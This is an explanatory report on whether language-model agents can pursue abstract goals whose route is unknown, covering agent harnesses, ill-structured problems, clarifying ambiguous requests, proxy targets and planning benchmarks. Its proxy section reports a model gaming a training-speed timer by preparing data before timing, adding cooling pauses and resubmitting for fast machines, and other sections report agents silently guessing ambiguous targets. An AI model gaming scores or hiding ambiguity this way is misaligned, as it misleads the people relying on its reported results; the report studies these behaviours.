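# Whether language model agents can pursue abstract goals whose path to success is unknown in advance

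## What it means for the route to a goal to be unknown

A language model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent takes an action, such as running code or pressing a key in a game, reads the result, and then takes another action. Companies and researchers use agents for programming, customer service, research and robotics.

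Much of the work that language model agents do follows a known route. For example, someone could write down the steps for converting a thousand files from one format to another before the agent starts, and the agent would only have to carry them out correctly. Other goals are abstract, meaning that people state the outcome they want without the steps, and often without an exact test of success. Nobody can list the steps to a goal like "Find a better way to train a language model" beforehand, because anyone who could would already have most of the answer. Whether agents can pursue such goals depends on several abilities, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

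### The agent loop

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a probability distribution over possible output texts. Software then draws the response from that distribution. The model needs additional software, which engineers call the harness, to open a file or press a key. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

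*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

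So the loop stops when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the work has succeeded. A model can output "I fixed the bug" about a program that still fails. For this reason, *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists control as one of four things a harness must have, alongside the loop, the tools and some management of what the model reads. Control means at least one limit or check that works even if the model's account is wrong. Engineers can easily build such a check when the goal comes with a test, but they may not know what to check when it doesn't.

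The loop is also limited by how much text the model can handle. A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one run, input and output together. Each tool result lengthens the prompt, so a long attempt can fill the window. Codex then replaces the record of the work so far with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction, and continues from there. What the model can take into account at a given moment therefore depends on the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), how past work is stored, how the agent recovers from failures and when it stops also depend on the harness.

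Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write the same loop in mathematical form. At each step the agent has a history *h*: everything it has observed so far, plus its own earlier reasoning and actions. It first generates some reasoning *z* and then an action *a*, so the probability of a step splits in two:

P(*z*, *a* | *h*) = P(*z* | *h*) × P(*a* | *h*, *z*)

The first factor is the chance of writing that reasoning given the history, and the second is the chance of taking that action given the history and the reasoning. The environment has a true state, which the agent never sees directly. The agent gets only observations, such as an error message or a picture of a game board. A transition rule determines how actions change the state, and a reward sets what each outcome is worth.

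In this report, an agent "pursues" a goal if it acts towards an outcome and changes its actions when the results show that they are not working. The term describes behaviour and does not imply desire. That behaviour depends on both the model and the system around it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, locates agency in the coupling between the two. An experiment on an agent therefore tests one model in one harness, and the same model may do much better or worse in another.

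### Four things that may be unknown

The route to a goal can be unknown in more than one way. First, the agent may not know what counts as success, which in the notation above means it does not have the reward. This can happen with "Write a good novel", where perhaps nobody can define success, and with a game that leaves the player to guess its aim.

An agent may also know exactly what counts as success but not how its environment will respond to its actions. A chemist who wants a compound that melts at 80 degrees can measure the melting point of anything she makes, but she cannot always predict what a new reaction will produce. She lacks the transition rule and can only fill it in by running reactions.

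An agent can know its goal and the rules and still not know the steps that lead to the goal. In chess, the rules fit on a page and checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody can write out in advance the moves that will beat a strong opponent, because there are far too many possible sequences to examine. An agent that is missing either the goal or the rules won't know the steps either.

Finally, nobody may know whether the goal can be reached at all. Only a success or a proof of impossibility would settle the question. Until then, an agent has to decide when to give up, and its past failures are poor evidence for that decision, because even a thousand failed attempts look the same whether the next one would work or none ever could.

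### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Researchers had names for such goals long before language models existed. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a classic account of them. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, started from the opposite case and listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. It has a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
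2. Some representation, which Simon called a problem space, covers the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The problem space also covers the moves, including illegal ones that the solver may want to think about.
4. It has room for any knowledge that the solver could acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation reflects the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy.
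6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem falls short on at least one criterion in this list. The first criterion concerns what counts as success, and the fifth concerns how the surroundings work. The list does not require the goal to be reachable. Simon remarked that many problems may have no solution even when stated in exactly the form that a problem-solving program requires.

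Simon also argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Proving a theorem in formal logic looks well structured because a mechanical checker can verify the proof. But a person looking for the proof may borrow an analogy from another theorem, or step outside the logic and reason about it, and nobody listed those resources in advance. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it in practice, so a chess program maximizes an approximate score instead, and every reply from the opponent changes the problem a little. Simon came close to saying that the only well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a problem solver.

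Simon's example of an ill-structured problem was an architect designing a house. There is no definite test of a good house and no complete list of possible forms or materials. But the architect never has to deal with all of this at once. Thinking about the house leads to its structure, then to the utilities, and then to heating, which can be worked out from quantities such as the desired indoor temperature, the coldest likely night, and the heat lost through the walls. The task as a whole is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large." Simon concluded that an ordinary problem solver can handle ill-structured problems without any new kind of mental process, provided that it has a large memory that keeps supplying new constraints and options as they become relevant, and a way to take in the actual results of its actions.

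A language model agent closely resembles this design. The context window holds the small problem of the moment, training has given the model a huge store of possibly relevant knowledge, and tools bring in results from outside. If Simon was right, nothing bars such agents from pursuing ill-structured goals, but his argument does not show how well they will do. He admitted that the architect may undo one part of the design while fixing another, forget an early requirement, or never think of some criterion. An agent with a limited context window can make the same mistakes.

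Simon also conceded that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it structure before the program starts, though he rejected the strong form of some critics' claim that the real problem solving happens there. When the people running an experiment choose the score, the tools and the order of work in advance, they do part of the job themselves, so the agent's result is correspondingly weaker evidence about unknown routes.

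In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, published the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) were more pessimistic about a different set of problems, those of social policy, which they called "wicked". A wicked problem has no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation can tell when it is solved, but a planner trying to reduce crime stops because time, money or patience has run out. They held that social policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity to measure them against.

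A wicked problem differs from an ill-structured problem in Simon's sense because it has no single criterion for success to discover. Simon's architect starts without a criterion but acquires one piece by piece. Similarly, an agent in an unfamiliar game may discover the reward by exploring. But an agent asked to make a city's housing policy fair would find that people have different ideas of success, and more exploring would only document the disagreement. Somebody has to choose among those ideas. The agent's loop will end when the model writes its closing message, whether or not anyone has chosen well.

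### A safe with ten dials

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated how hard a search is when the steps are unknown, using an example he credited to D. P. Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and only one of the 100^10, or 10^20, combinations opens it. A person trying combinations blindly would go through about half of them on average, or 5 × 10^19 trials. At one trial per second, that would take about 1.6 trillion years.

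Now suppose that the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can then set the dials one at a time. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so all ten take about 500. At the same speed as before, the burglar opens the safe in under nine minutes.

Both combinations are the same length, and the safes differ only in whether the burglar learns anything before the end. Adding an eleventh dial multiplies the work on the silent safe by 100 but adds only 50 trials on the clicking one. A silent safe with just two dials takes 5,000 trials on average, ten times as many as a clicking safe with ten. The difficulty of the search therefore depends more on intermediate feedback than on length. It also depends on how often the feedback comes. If the safe clicked only when a pair of neighbouring dials was right, the burglar would need about 25,000 trials,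 and if it clicked only for each half of the combination, about ten billion.

Simon argued that ordinary problem solving works the same way. Someone looking for a proof tries a transformation, checks whether the result seems closer to the theorem, and continues or turns back accordingly. These signs of progress guide the search as the clicks do, and Simon called the process selective trial and error.

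Feedback on real tasks is rarely as good as the clicks in the example, which are always right and let the burglar set each dial without disturbing the others. A dial that clicked at a wrong setting would be worse than a silent one, since the burglar would leave it there and never open the safe. Simon warned that the example may exaggerate the saving because it treats every combination as equally likely, which is seldom true. When some combinations are more likely than others, the burglar can also use Simon's other source of selectivity, previous experience. A burglar who knows that people like to use birthdays can skip most of the combinations without hearing a click. Language models gain a great deal of such experience in training, so a route that the task doesn't provide may already be familiar to the model from something similar. An experimenter has to rule this out before crediting an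 agent with finding the route.

### Three goals

Three goals will recur in what follows, and they differ in what is unknown.

| Goal | What counts as success | How the surroundings work | Which steps lead there | Whether it can be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program that fails a test | Known | Mostly known | Unknown | Very likely |
| Win a game whose rules and aim nobody explains | Unknown at first | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: people have done it |
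| Invent a better way to train a model | Partly known | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown in general |

Repairing a program is the mildest case of an unknown route. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a request to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent may read a handful of files and run the existing tests to find out which ones fail. Then it changes the code and reruns the tests, perhaps fixes a problem found by a style checker, and tests one last time. The agent can read all the code, and the programming language behaves as documented, but at the start it doesn't know which lines to change. The repair is almost certainly possible, though not guaranteed, since two tests can contradict each other and then no edit will satisfy both. The agent gets frequent feedback with little effort, because an error message usually gives a line number and the tests are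 easy to rerun.

The game comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use, at most, a handful of keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or what wins a level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that agents do see their progress across levels. An agent can therefore recognize success afterwards, even though it could not have described it beforehand. The designers know that the goal is reachable because human testers solved every game.

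Within a level, every move produces a new picture, which may show how the game works but need not show whether the player is any closer to winning. Random moves are also unlikely to beat levels after the first, because the designers ran random play for up to a million steps and required those levels to remain unbeaten.

The third goal, inventing a better way to train a model, is closest to real research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of it by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The agents had to discover a training technique that would match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Success is measured by a number, so the agents know roughly what they are aiming for. But nobody can reliably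 predict how a new technique will affect a model, so the agents have to train one to find out. Training gives them feedback, but their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Epoch's researchers knew that the improvement was attainable because people had already achieved it. A laboratory looking for the next technique can't be sure that one exists. It also has to decide which tasks the technique should improve, at what cost, and for which models. People still make these judgements. *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

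## Turning an abstract goal into a target that can be checked

A short request leaves many judgements open, and an agent has to make at least some of them before it can do anything useful. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Make the shop faster." The agent might take this to mean reducing the average loading time of the shop's pages. It would then start by timing every page, and would probably go on to compress the pictures. Or it might take the request to mean reducing the time a customer needs to complete a purchase. It would then start by recording a test purchase, and most of the work might be in the code that contacts the card company. Both targets are easy to measure and each has an obvious first step, but progress on one may do nothing for the other.

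Once the agent starts timing pages, it has in effect chosen the first target, even if it never says so. Before that, it could look for evidence, such as messages from customers who gave up at the checkout, or ask the owner. It could also assume an answer, which is sometimes right, since asking about every detail would waste the owner's time. In an unfamiliar game, the agent has nobody to ask and must infer the aim.

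### An agent that sets its own tasks

An agent given no request has to choose the whole target itself. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave this choice to Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. At the start of each run, the model read any message from the user and wrote a task for itself, drawing on its notes from earlier runs. It then solved the task in the usual loop. Its tools let it list, read and write files, and its instructions encouraged it to explore them. The harness cleared the record of each run, so the model could carry over only what it had saved to a file.

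The agent did well with clear instructions. It could find a task in one file, solve it and write the answer in another. When asked which query the user would send next, it found the list of queries in the program's code and answered correctly. But it failed at deliberately ambiguous tasks. It sometimes gave up too early or didn't explore its files enough to work out what a vague request referred to.

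When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognize perfect numbers or square numbers. These exercises are common in the text that models learn from, and each has an obvious test of success. If the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the answer without the task, it set itself the same task again in the next run. Its tasks were more varied when its instructions encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. Users could steer it towards newer ideas, but the effect soon wore off because it didn't save their advice.

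The study is weak evidence about frontier models and is more useful as a list of failures to look for. Nachkov and colleagues described what they saw in one small model, but they did not report success rates or compare it with a larger model. They suspected that the model chose tasks badly because nobody had trained it to generate them, but they did not test this by training one. A larger model might choose better tasks, or it might choose harder exercises that still don't build towards anything.

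### What people supplied to GPT-5.6 Sol

A much stronger model seemed to do far better with a vague request. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable processors, launch the training script and check that everything was running. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

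The prompt left out details but named the main steps, and success meant a training job that ran properly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

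Sol's task may have been smaller than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* (2026), calls the achievement "impressive but overstated" and quotes an exchange about it. Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI whether Sol had only made small changes to a scheduling file and started a run in a controlled environment, separate from Luna's actual post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had not come close to rebuilding the company's infrastructure and data from scratch, but had done much more than press a play button, and that the task had previously needed skilled employees. He did not say whether the run was part of Luna's actual post-training.

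People therefore supplied the infrastructure, the data, most of the configuration and the decision to train Luna. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also reports that Sol scored 57.9% on an index of AI research tests, against 41.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5, but OpenAI chose the tasks and the scoring there too. The Luna case is good evidence that a frontier model can fill in missing technical details when earlier work contains most of the answers, but little evidence about whether the model could have decided what was worth training.

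### Asking or assuming

Neither case shows how often agents pick the wrong target when a request has two reasonable readings. Several experiments in 2026 measured this by removing information from clear requests.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for when an agent should ask for clarification. The agent should go ahead if the request and the data together allow exactly one reasonable reading, and ask if they allow more than one. In one task, the agent originally had to predict the column "count" in a bicycle-sharing dataset. In the unclear version, that column was renamed "val_1", a made-up column "val_2" contained the same values in a different order, and the agent had to predict "value".

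Five agents, including ones built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted 51 tasks of this kind. They chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the tasks, about what they would get by choosing at random between two equally plausible columns. More worryingly, no agent ever mentioned the ambiguity. The programs ran and produced well-formed predictions, so a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. When the researchers let the agents ask one question before starting, the answers recovered much of the lost performance. But when the instructions encouraged questions, agents also asked about tasks that were already clear, and when the instructions discouraged them, agents went back to guessing silently.

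A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it.

Newer models are better at working out what to ask, at least in tests that give them a way to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five hidden gaps or contradictions, most of which an agent would notice only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Those results are from April, when the best average across the two kinds of task was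 about 24% for tasks solved and 44% for the quality of the questions. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists scores of 79.67 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 65.32 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Agents still rarely ask for clarification when nothing in their instructions suggests that a request may be incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the literature and write reports. On one set of questions with the important details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18% of runs and stated an assumption in 8%. In the other 74%, it did not indicate that anything was missing. Two smaller models almost never asked.

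One of the original questions was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question omitted the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.83 to 0.42. No agent could have guessed the operation from the shortened question, so the drop reflects the missing detail rather than poor reasoning. Across the study, removing details had no significant effect on how well the cited sources supported the reports, so a reader would not discover the problem by checking the references.

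Telling agents to ask about missing requirements works fairly well. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents first questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking its own questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. Asking questions therefore closed (49 − 6) / (75 − 6), or about 62%, of the gap between working without answers and having the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

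Asking the client doesn't help when the client doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment, but the shop's records show that most of these payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that simply follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The owner would certainly want one charge per order but doesn't know that the request puts this at risk, and the agent can find out only by reading the records.

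Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like this one, each with five requirements that the work had to meet to count as a success. When the instructions listed all the requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64% of the tasks at the first attempt. With only the owner's partial request, it succeeded on 11% at the first attempt and 30% within four attempts. After each failure, it was given a description of something that had gone wrong in use.

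The product makes the loss look worse than it is, because Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements on its first attempt, down from 89%. But all eight frontier models in the study showed a similar drop in success. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the agent ran a test whose output showed the problem but did not fix the problem.

### How a proxy comes apart from the goal

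An agent that has settled on a target can still go wrong, because the target is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. Suppose the shop has ten pages. The checkout takes 8 seconds to load and the other nine take 1 second each, so the average is (8 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.7 seconds. The owner cares about the checkout, because that is where customers give up, but has told the agent to reduce the average. The agent could make any of three changes:

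| Change | Average loading time | Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 s | 8 s |
| Cut the checkout to 4 seconds | 1.3 s | 4 s |
| Cut the nine other pages to 0.5 seconds each | 1.25 s | 8 s |
| Add ten nearly empty pages that load in 0.1 seconds | 0.9 s | 8 s |

Only the first change helps at the checkout, and it gives the smallest improvement in the average. Speeding up the other pages is a real improvement, but it doesn't serve the goal. Adding empty pages is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a target in a way that defeats its purpose. The average would have been a good proxy if the agent had considered only changes to the checkout. It fails because other changes also affect it, and an agent that searches more widely is more likely to find them. Research agents can also drift by replacing an ambitious aim with an easier one, even when nobody has given them a score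 to raise.

A contest in 2026 produced a program that combined real progress with specification gaming. Three models had to train a neural network to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single processor. The goal was a more efficient training method, and the proxy was the number of seconds on a timer. Each model made five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

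The best program people had published took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the organizers gave them an older program that took 2.59 seconds. The models sped that one up mainly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered starting training on smaller images, but neither tried it.

Claude Fable 5 did try training on smaller pictures first. Its best program started with pictures reduced from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, moved up to 28 by 28, and finished at full size. The network needed a slightly longer schedule, but the early steps were so much faster that the total time fell. Researchers had used this technique for years on larger pictures, but the published CIFAR record programs did not use it. Together with some further engineering, the technique cut the time to 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%.

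The same program also lowered its measured time in ways that didn't make training more efficient. It prepared its pictures before the timer started, which would have given it a time of 1.766 seconds, and selecting faster machines could bring that down to 1.726. It also waited 60 seconds before each timed run to let the processor cool, which saved about nine thousandths of a second. In another attempt, Fable spent about 60 rounds resubmitting its work, hoping to get a fast machine. Fable's improvement was 22% on the timer that the models saw during the contest.

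Fable's messages during the contest suggest that it could tell some of these changes apart from real progress. It called changes to the training method and the low-level code "genuine", but didn't use that word for the cooling pause or the search for fast machines. But it treated preparing the pictures early as fair, although the original program's timing had included that work.

The doubtful changes also tended to come late. In its best attempt, Fable said it was finished with half of its tokens left. The harness automatically prompted it to keep improving its score, and Fable next proposed the cooling pause. An agent that has run out of honest improvements can follow such an instruction only by finding a new one or by gaming the score.

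The organizers had to correct the results afterwards. They counted preparation time in every program's result, averaged the results over many machines, and ran Fable's best program 200 times to get a reliable figure. To do this, they had to understand what each change did and know that the timer was meant to measure training efficiency.

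## Planning by explicit reasoning

Once an agent has settled on a target, it can plan, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results before taking them. Language models plan mainly through explicit reasoning, which is text they write before acting and in which they can compare options and work out the consequences. The predictions depend on the agent's world model, its working account of how its surroundings respond to its actions.

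Let *h* again be the agent's history, and *a* an action it could take next. Suppose the agent would then collect rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on over *n* steps. The long-run value of the action is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ | *h*, *a*]

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is, provided that the agent chooses well from then on. A planner takes the action with the highest *Q*. A greedy agent takes the action with the best score for the next step alone.

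Suppose an agent repairing a program can start in two ways. Suppressing the error message makes most of the tests pass immediately, so that step scores 0.8, but the fault remains and the finished program scores 0.3. Rewriting the faulty function breaks several tests at first, so that step scores 0.4, but the finished program scores 0.9. A greedy agent suppresses the message because that step scores higher. An agent with lookahead predicts the final score each step leads to, and starts rewriting because 0.9 is higher than 0.3.

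Lookahead helps only if the predictions are accurate enough. If the rewrite works with probability *p* and otherwise produces a worthless program, its expected result is 0.9*p*, which is higher than 0.3 only when *p* is above one third.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways language model agents plan by how far an agent commits itself before it acts. Some agents write a whole plan at the start and repair it when something goes wrong. This keeps the plan coherent, but one early mistake can spoil all of it. Others decide on one action at a time, as in the basic agent loop. They take in new information immediately, but they run the model many times and can drift from the goal. Tree search falls between these extremes. The agent writes out several possible continuations, estimates how each would end, and only then acts. This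 takes more computation per action because the agent has to predict many futures that never happen.

### Greedy choice and lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is usually greedy, meaning that the model picks the step that looks most plausible at the moment. They add that early mistakes made this way are hard to undo.

They tested this on questions about networks of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. Each question came with part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, so no failure could be due to a missing fact. The researchers kept the model fixed, by default the small LLaMA 3.1 8B, and varied only how the agent chose links.

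Some links were traps that had the best next-step score but led away from the answer. The greedy agent took a trap at the first step 55.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for an agent with simple lookahead. After its first mistake, the greedy agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and the lookahead agent in 22.4%. When the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct link, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced every agent into a trap, all failed. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

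Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial routes with the best scores so far, did not solve the problem. In the program example, an agent that kept two routes would still have the rewrite among them. But if a second quick fix also scored 0.8 at first, the agent would keep the two quick fixes and drop the rewrite before learning how it ended. Wang and colleagues prove that beam search can fail this way whatever fixed number of routes it keeps. In their experiments, it took the trap 71.9% of the time, even more often than greedy choice, although it answered somewhat more questions correctly.

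Their remedy, FLARE, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a few candidate actions.
2. The software simulates what would follow, by default up to three actions deep.
3. A model compares the simulated sequences and scores each one as a whole.
4. Each action's value becomes the average score of the sequences that passed through it.
5. The agent takes only the best first action, then searches again from the new situation.

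FLARE decides which action to simulate next by adding a bonus to each action's current value:

value + *c* × √(log *N* / (*n* + 1))

*N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the current situation, *n* is the number that tried this action, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. An action the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so one poor early simulation doesn't rule it out.

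FLARE raised average accuracy across four models and two kinds of agent from 59.8% to 71.8% on the hardest of three question sets, and by 11 to 12 points on the other two. In one kind of agent, the 8-billion-parameter model with FLARE scored 73.9% on the hardest set, while the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice scored 68.6%.

FLARE can still miss a reward that lies beyond the steps it simulates. In a task of *H* steps, an agent that counts only the rewards from its next *k* actions can, in the worst case, miss (*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1) rewards, rounded down. For example, an agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task can miss five rewards, even though a better choice was available each time.

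The experiments show that lookahead helps a greedy agent, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning is always greedy. The proofs assume an agent that scores each step without considering what follows. But a model can write out what might follow from a step before choosing it, and training can improve this ability. In the same paper's tests on text-based household tasks, a common step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. A model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, reached 77.4% without FLARE's search.

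A newer model also seems to work through consequences in its reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rebuilding a set of towers one block at a time. When the model succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest possible plan, regardless of the plan's length. Summaries of that reasoning list the blocks on top of each target and the order in which to remove them, which a model that only picked a plausible next move would not need to work out first.

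But following one sequence to its end is different from comparing several. Because Blocksworld has a simple recipe (clear everything above a wanted block, then build), Bohnet and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini was repeating a learned pattern. When they put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the order of work mattered more, the model still solved about 58% of the problems. The share solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

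### The dispute over whether language models plan

For several years, researchers disputed whether language models could plan at all. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others at Arizona State University led the sceptics. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), gives a model the rules of a small world, a starting state and a goal, and a program checks whether the model's plan works. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they found that only about 3% of the models' plans ran without errors and reached their goals.

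*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) offered the explanation that models were probably retrieving approximate copies of plans from their training text. If so, a model should fail when familiar words disappear, even if the puzzle stays the same. The sceptics tested this with Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names in the puzzle with unrelated ones. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program because it uses only the rules.

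*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, on problems with three to five blocks, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% with the usual names, but no such model reached 5% with the names changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% with the usual names and 52.8% with the names changed. The paper calls this a major advance, but o1-preview solved only 23.63% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was made impossible, it correctly recognized this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan anyway in 54%.

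Later models overturned the claim that language models cannot plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight puzzle worlds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks:

| Planner | Tasks solved, usual names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
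| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks with the usual names and 31 with random ones. These problems were far larger than the ones models failed to solve in 2024. In its reasoning, it often recognized Blocksworld and three of the other worlds from their structure, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped. But in the four worlds it never recognized, random names reduced the number of tasks it solved only from 141 to 134.

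Weaker models still depend a good deal on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. The model solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced.

The sceptics were largely right about the models they first tested, and some of their objections still hold. A conventional program runs on one processor core, often finishes in seconds, and produces plans that are correct by design. A large language model needs a cluster of processors, and someone has to check its plans. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional programs are still far better at finding a shortest one.

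These results show that strong models can find a long sequence of steps that nobody gave them. But each test states all the rules and the complete starting position, so the model can in principle work out the answer without interacting with the world.

### When the agent loses track of the situation

The situation changes as an agent acts, so a plan that suited an earlier situation may be useless. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents lose track of the world before their actions start to fail.

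Song and Cai built three simulated tasks in which agents moved objects between containers, got through locked doors, or ran software tools in an order where some tools needed the output of others. At each step, one run of the model chose an action, and another updated a written description of the world. The simulator kept the true state, so they could measure how much of the description was correct. They counted an agent as having lost track when the recent average of this share fell below half, and compared that moment with the agent's first invalid action, such as trying to go through a locked door.

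Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini lost track before their first invalid action in 71% to 78% of the failed runs that allowed a comparison, typically two steps before. In nearly all the rest, both happened at the same step. The descriptions were still 79% to 88% correct three steps before the invalid action, but only 37% to 46% correct at the action itself. A harness that checked the descriptions could therefore often catch the problem early. The order of events also suggests that bad descriptions cause bad actions, but correcting the description and seeing whether the agent recovers would be a stronger test.

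Success also fell abruptly as the tasks grew. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at the smallest size, 5 on the researchers' scale, and never at 20 or above. A finer test placed the drop at about 14. Song and Cai compare this drop to water boiling and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gradual decline.

That inference is doubtful, because small errors multiply over a long task. If an agent must get 40 steps right and has a 99% chance on each, it succeeds 0.99^40, or about 67%, of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 13% of the time. A small drop in accuracy per step can therefore cause a fairly sharp fall in success, even if there is no fixed limit on what the agent can track. The results also don't clearly show that stronger models last longer, since GPT-4o mini broke down at about 19 and the larger GPT-4o at about 16. All of the models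 were small or old, so the points at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models would fail.

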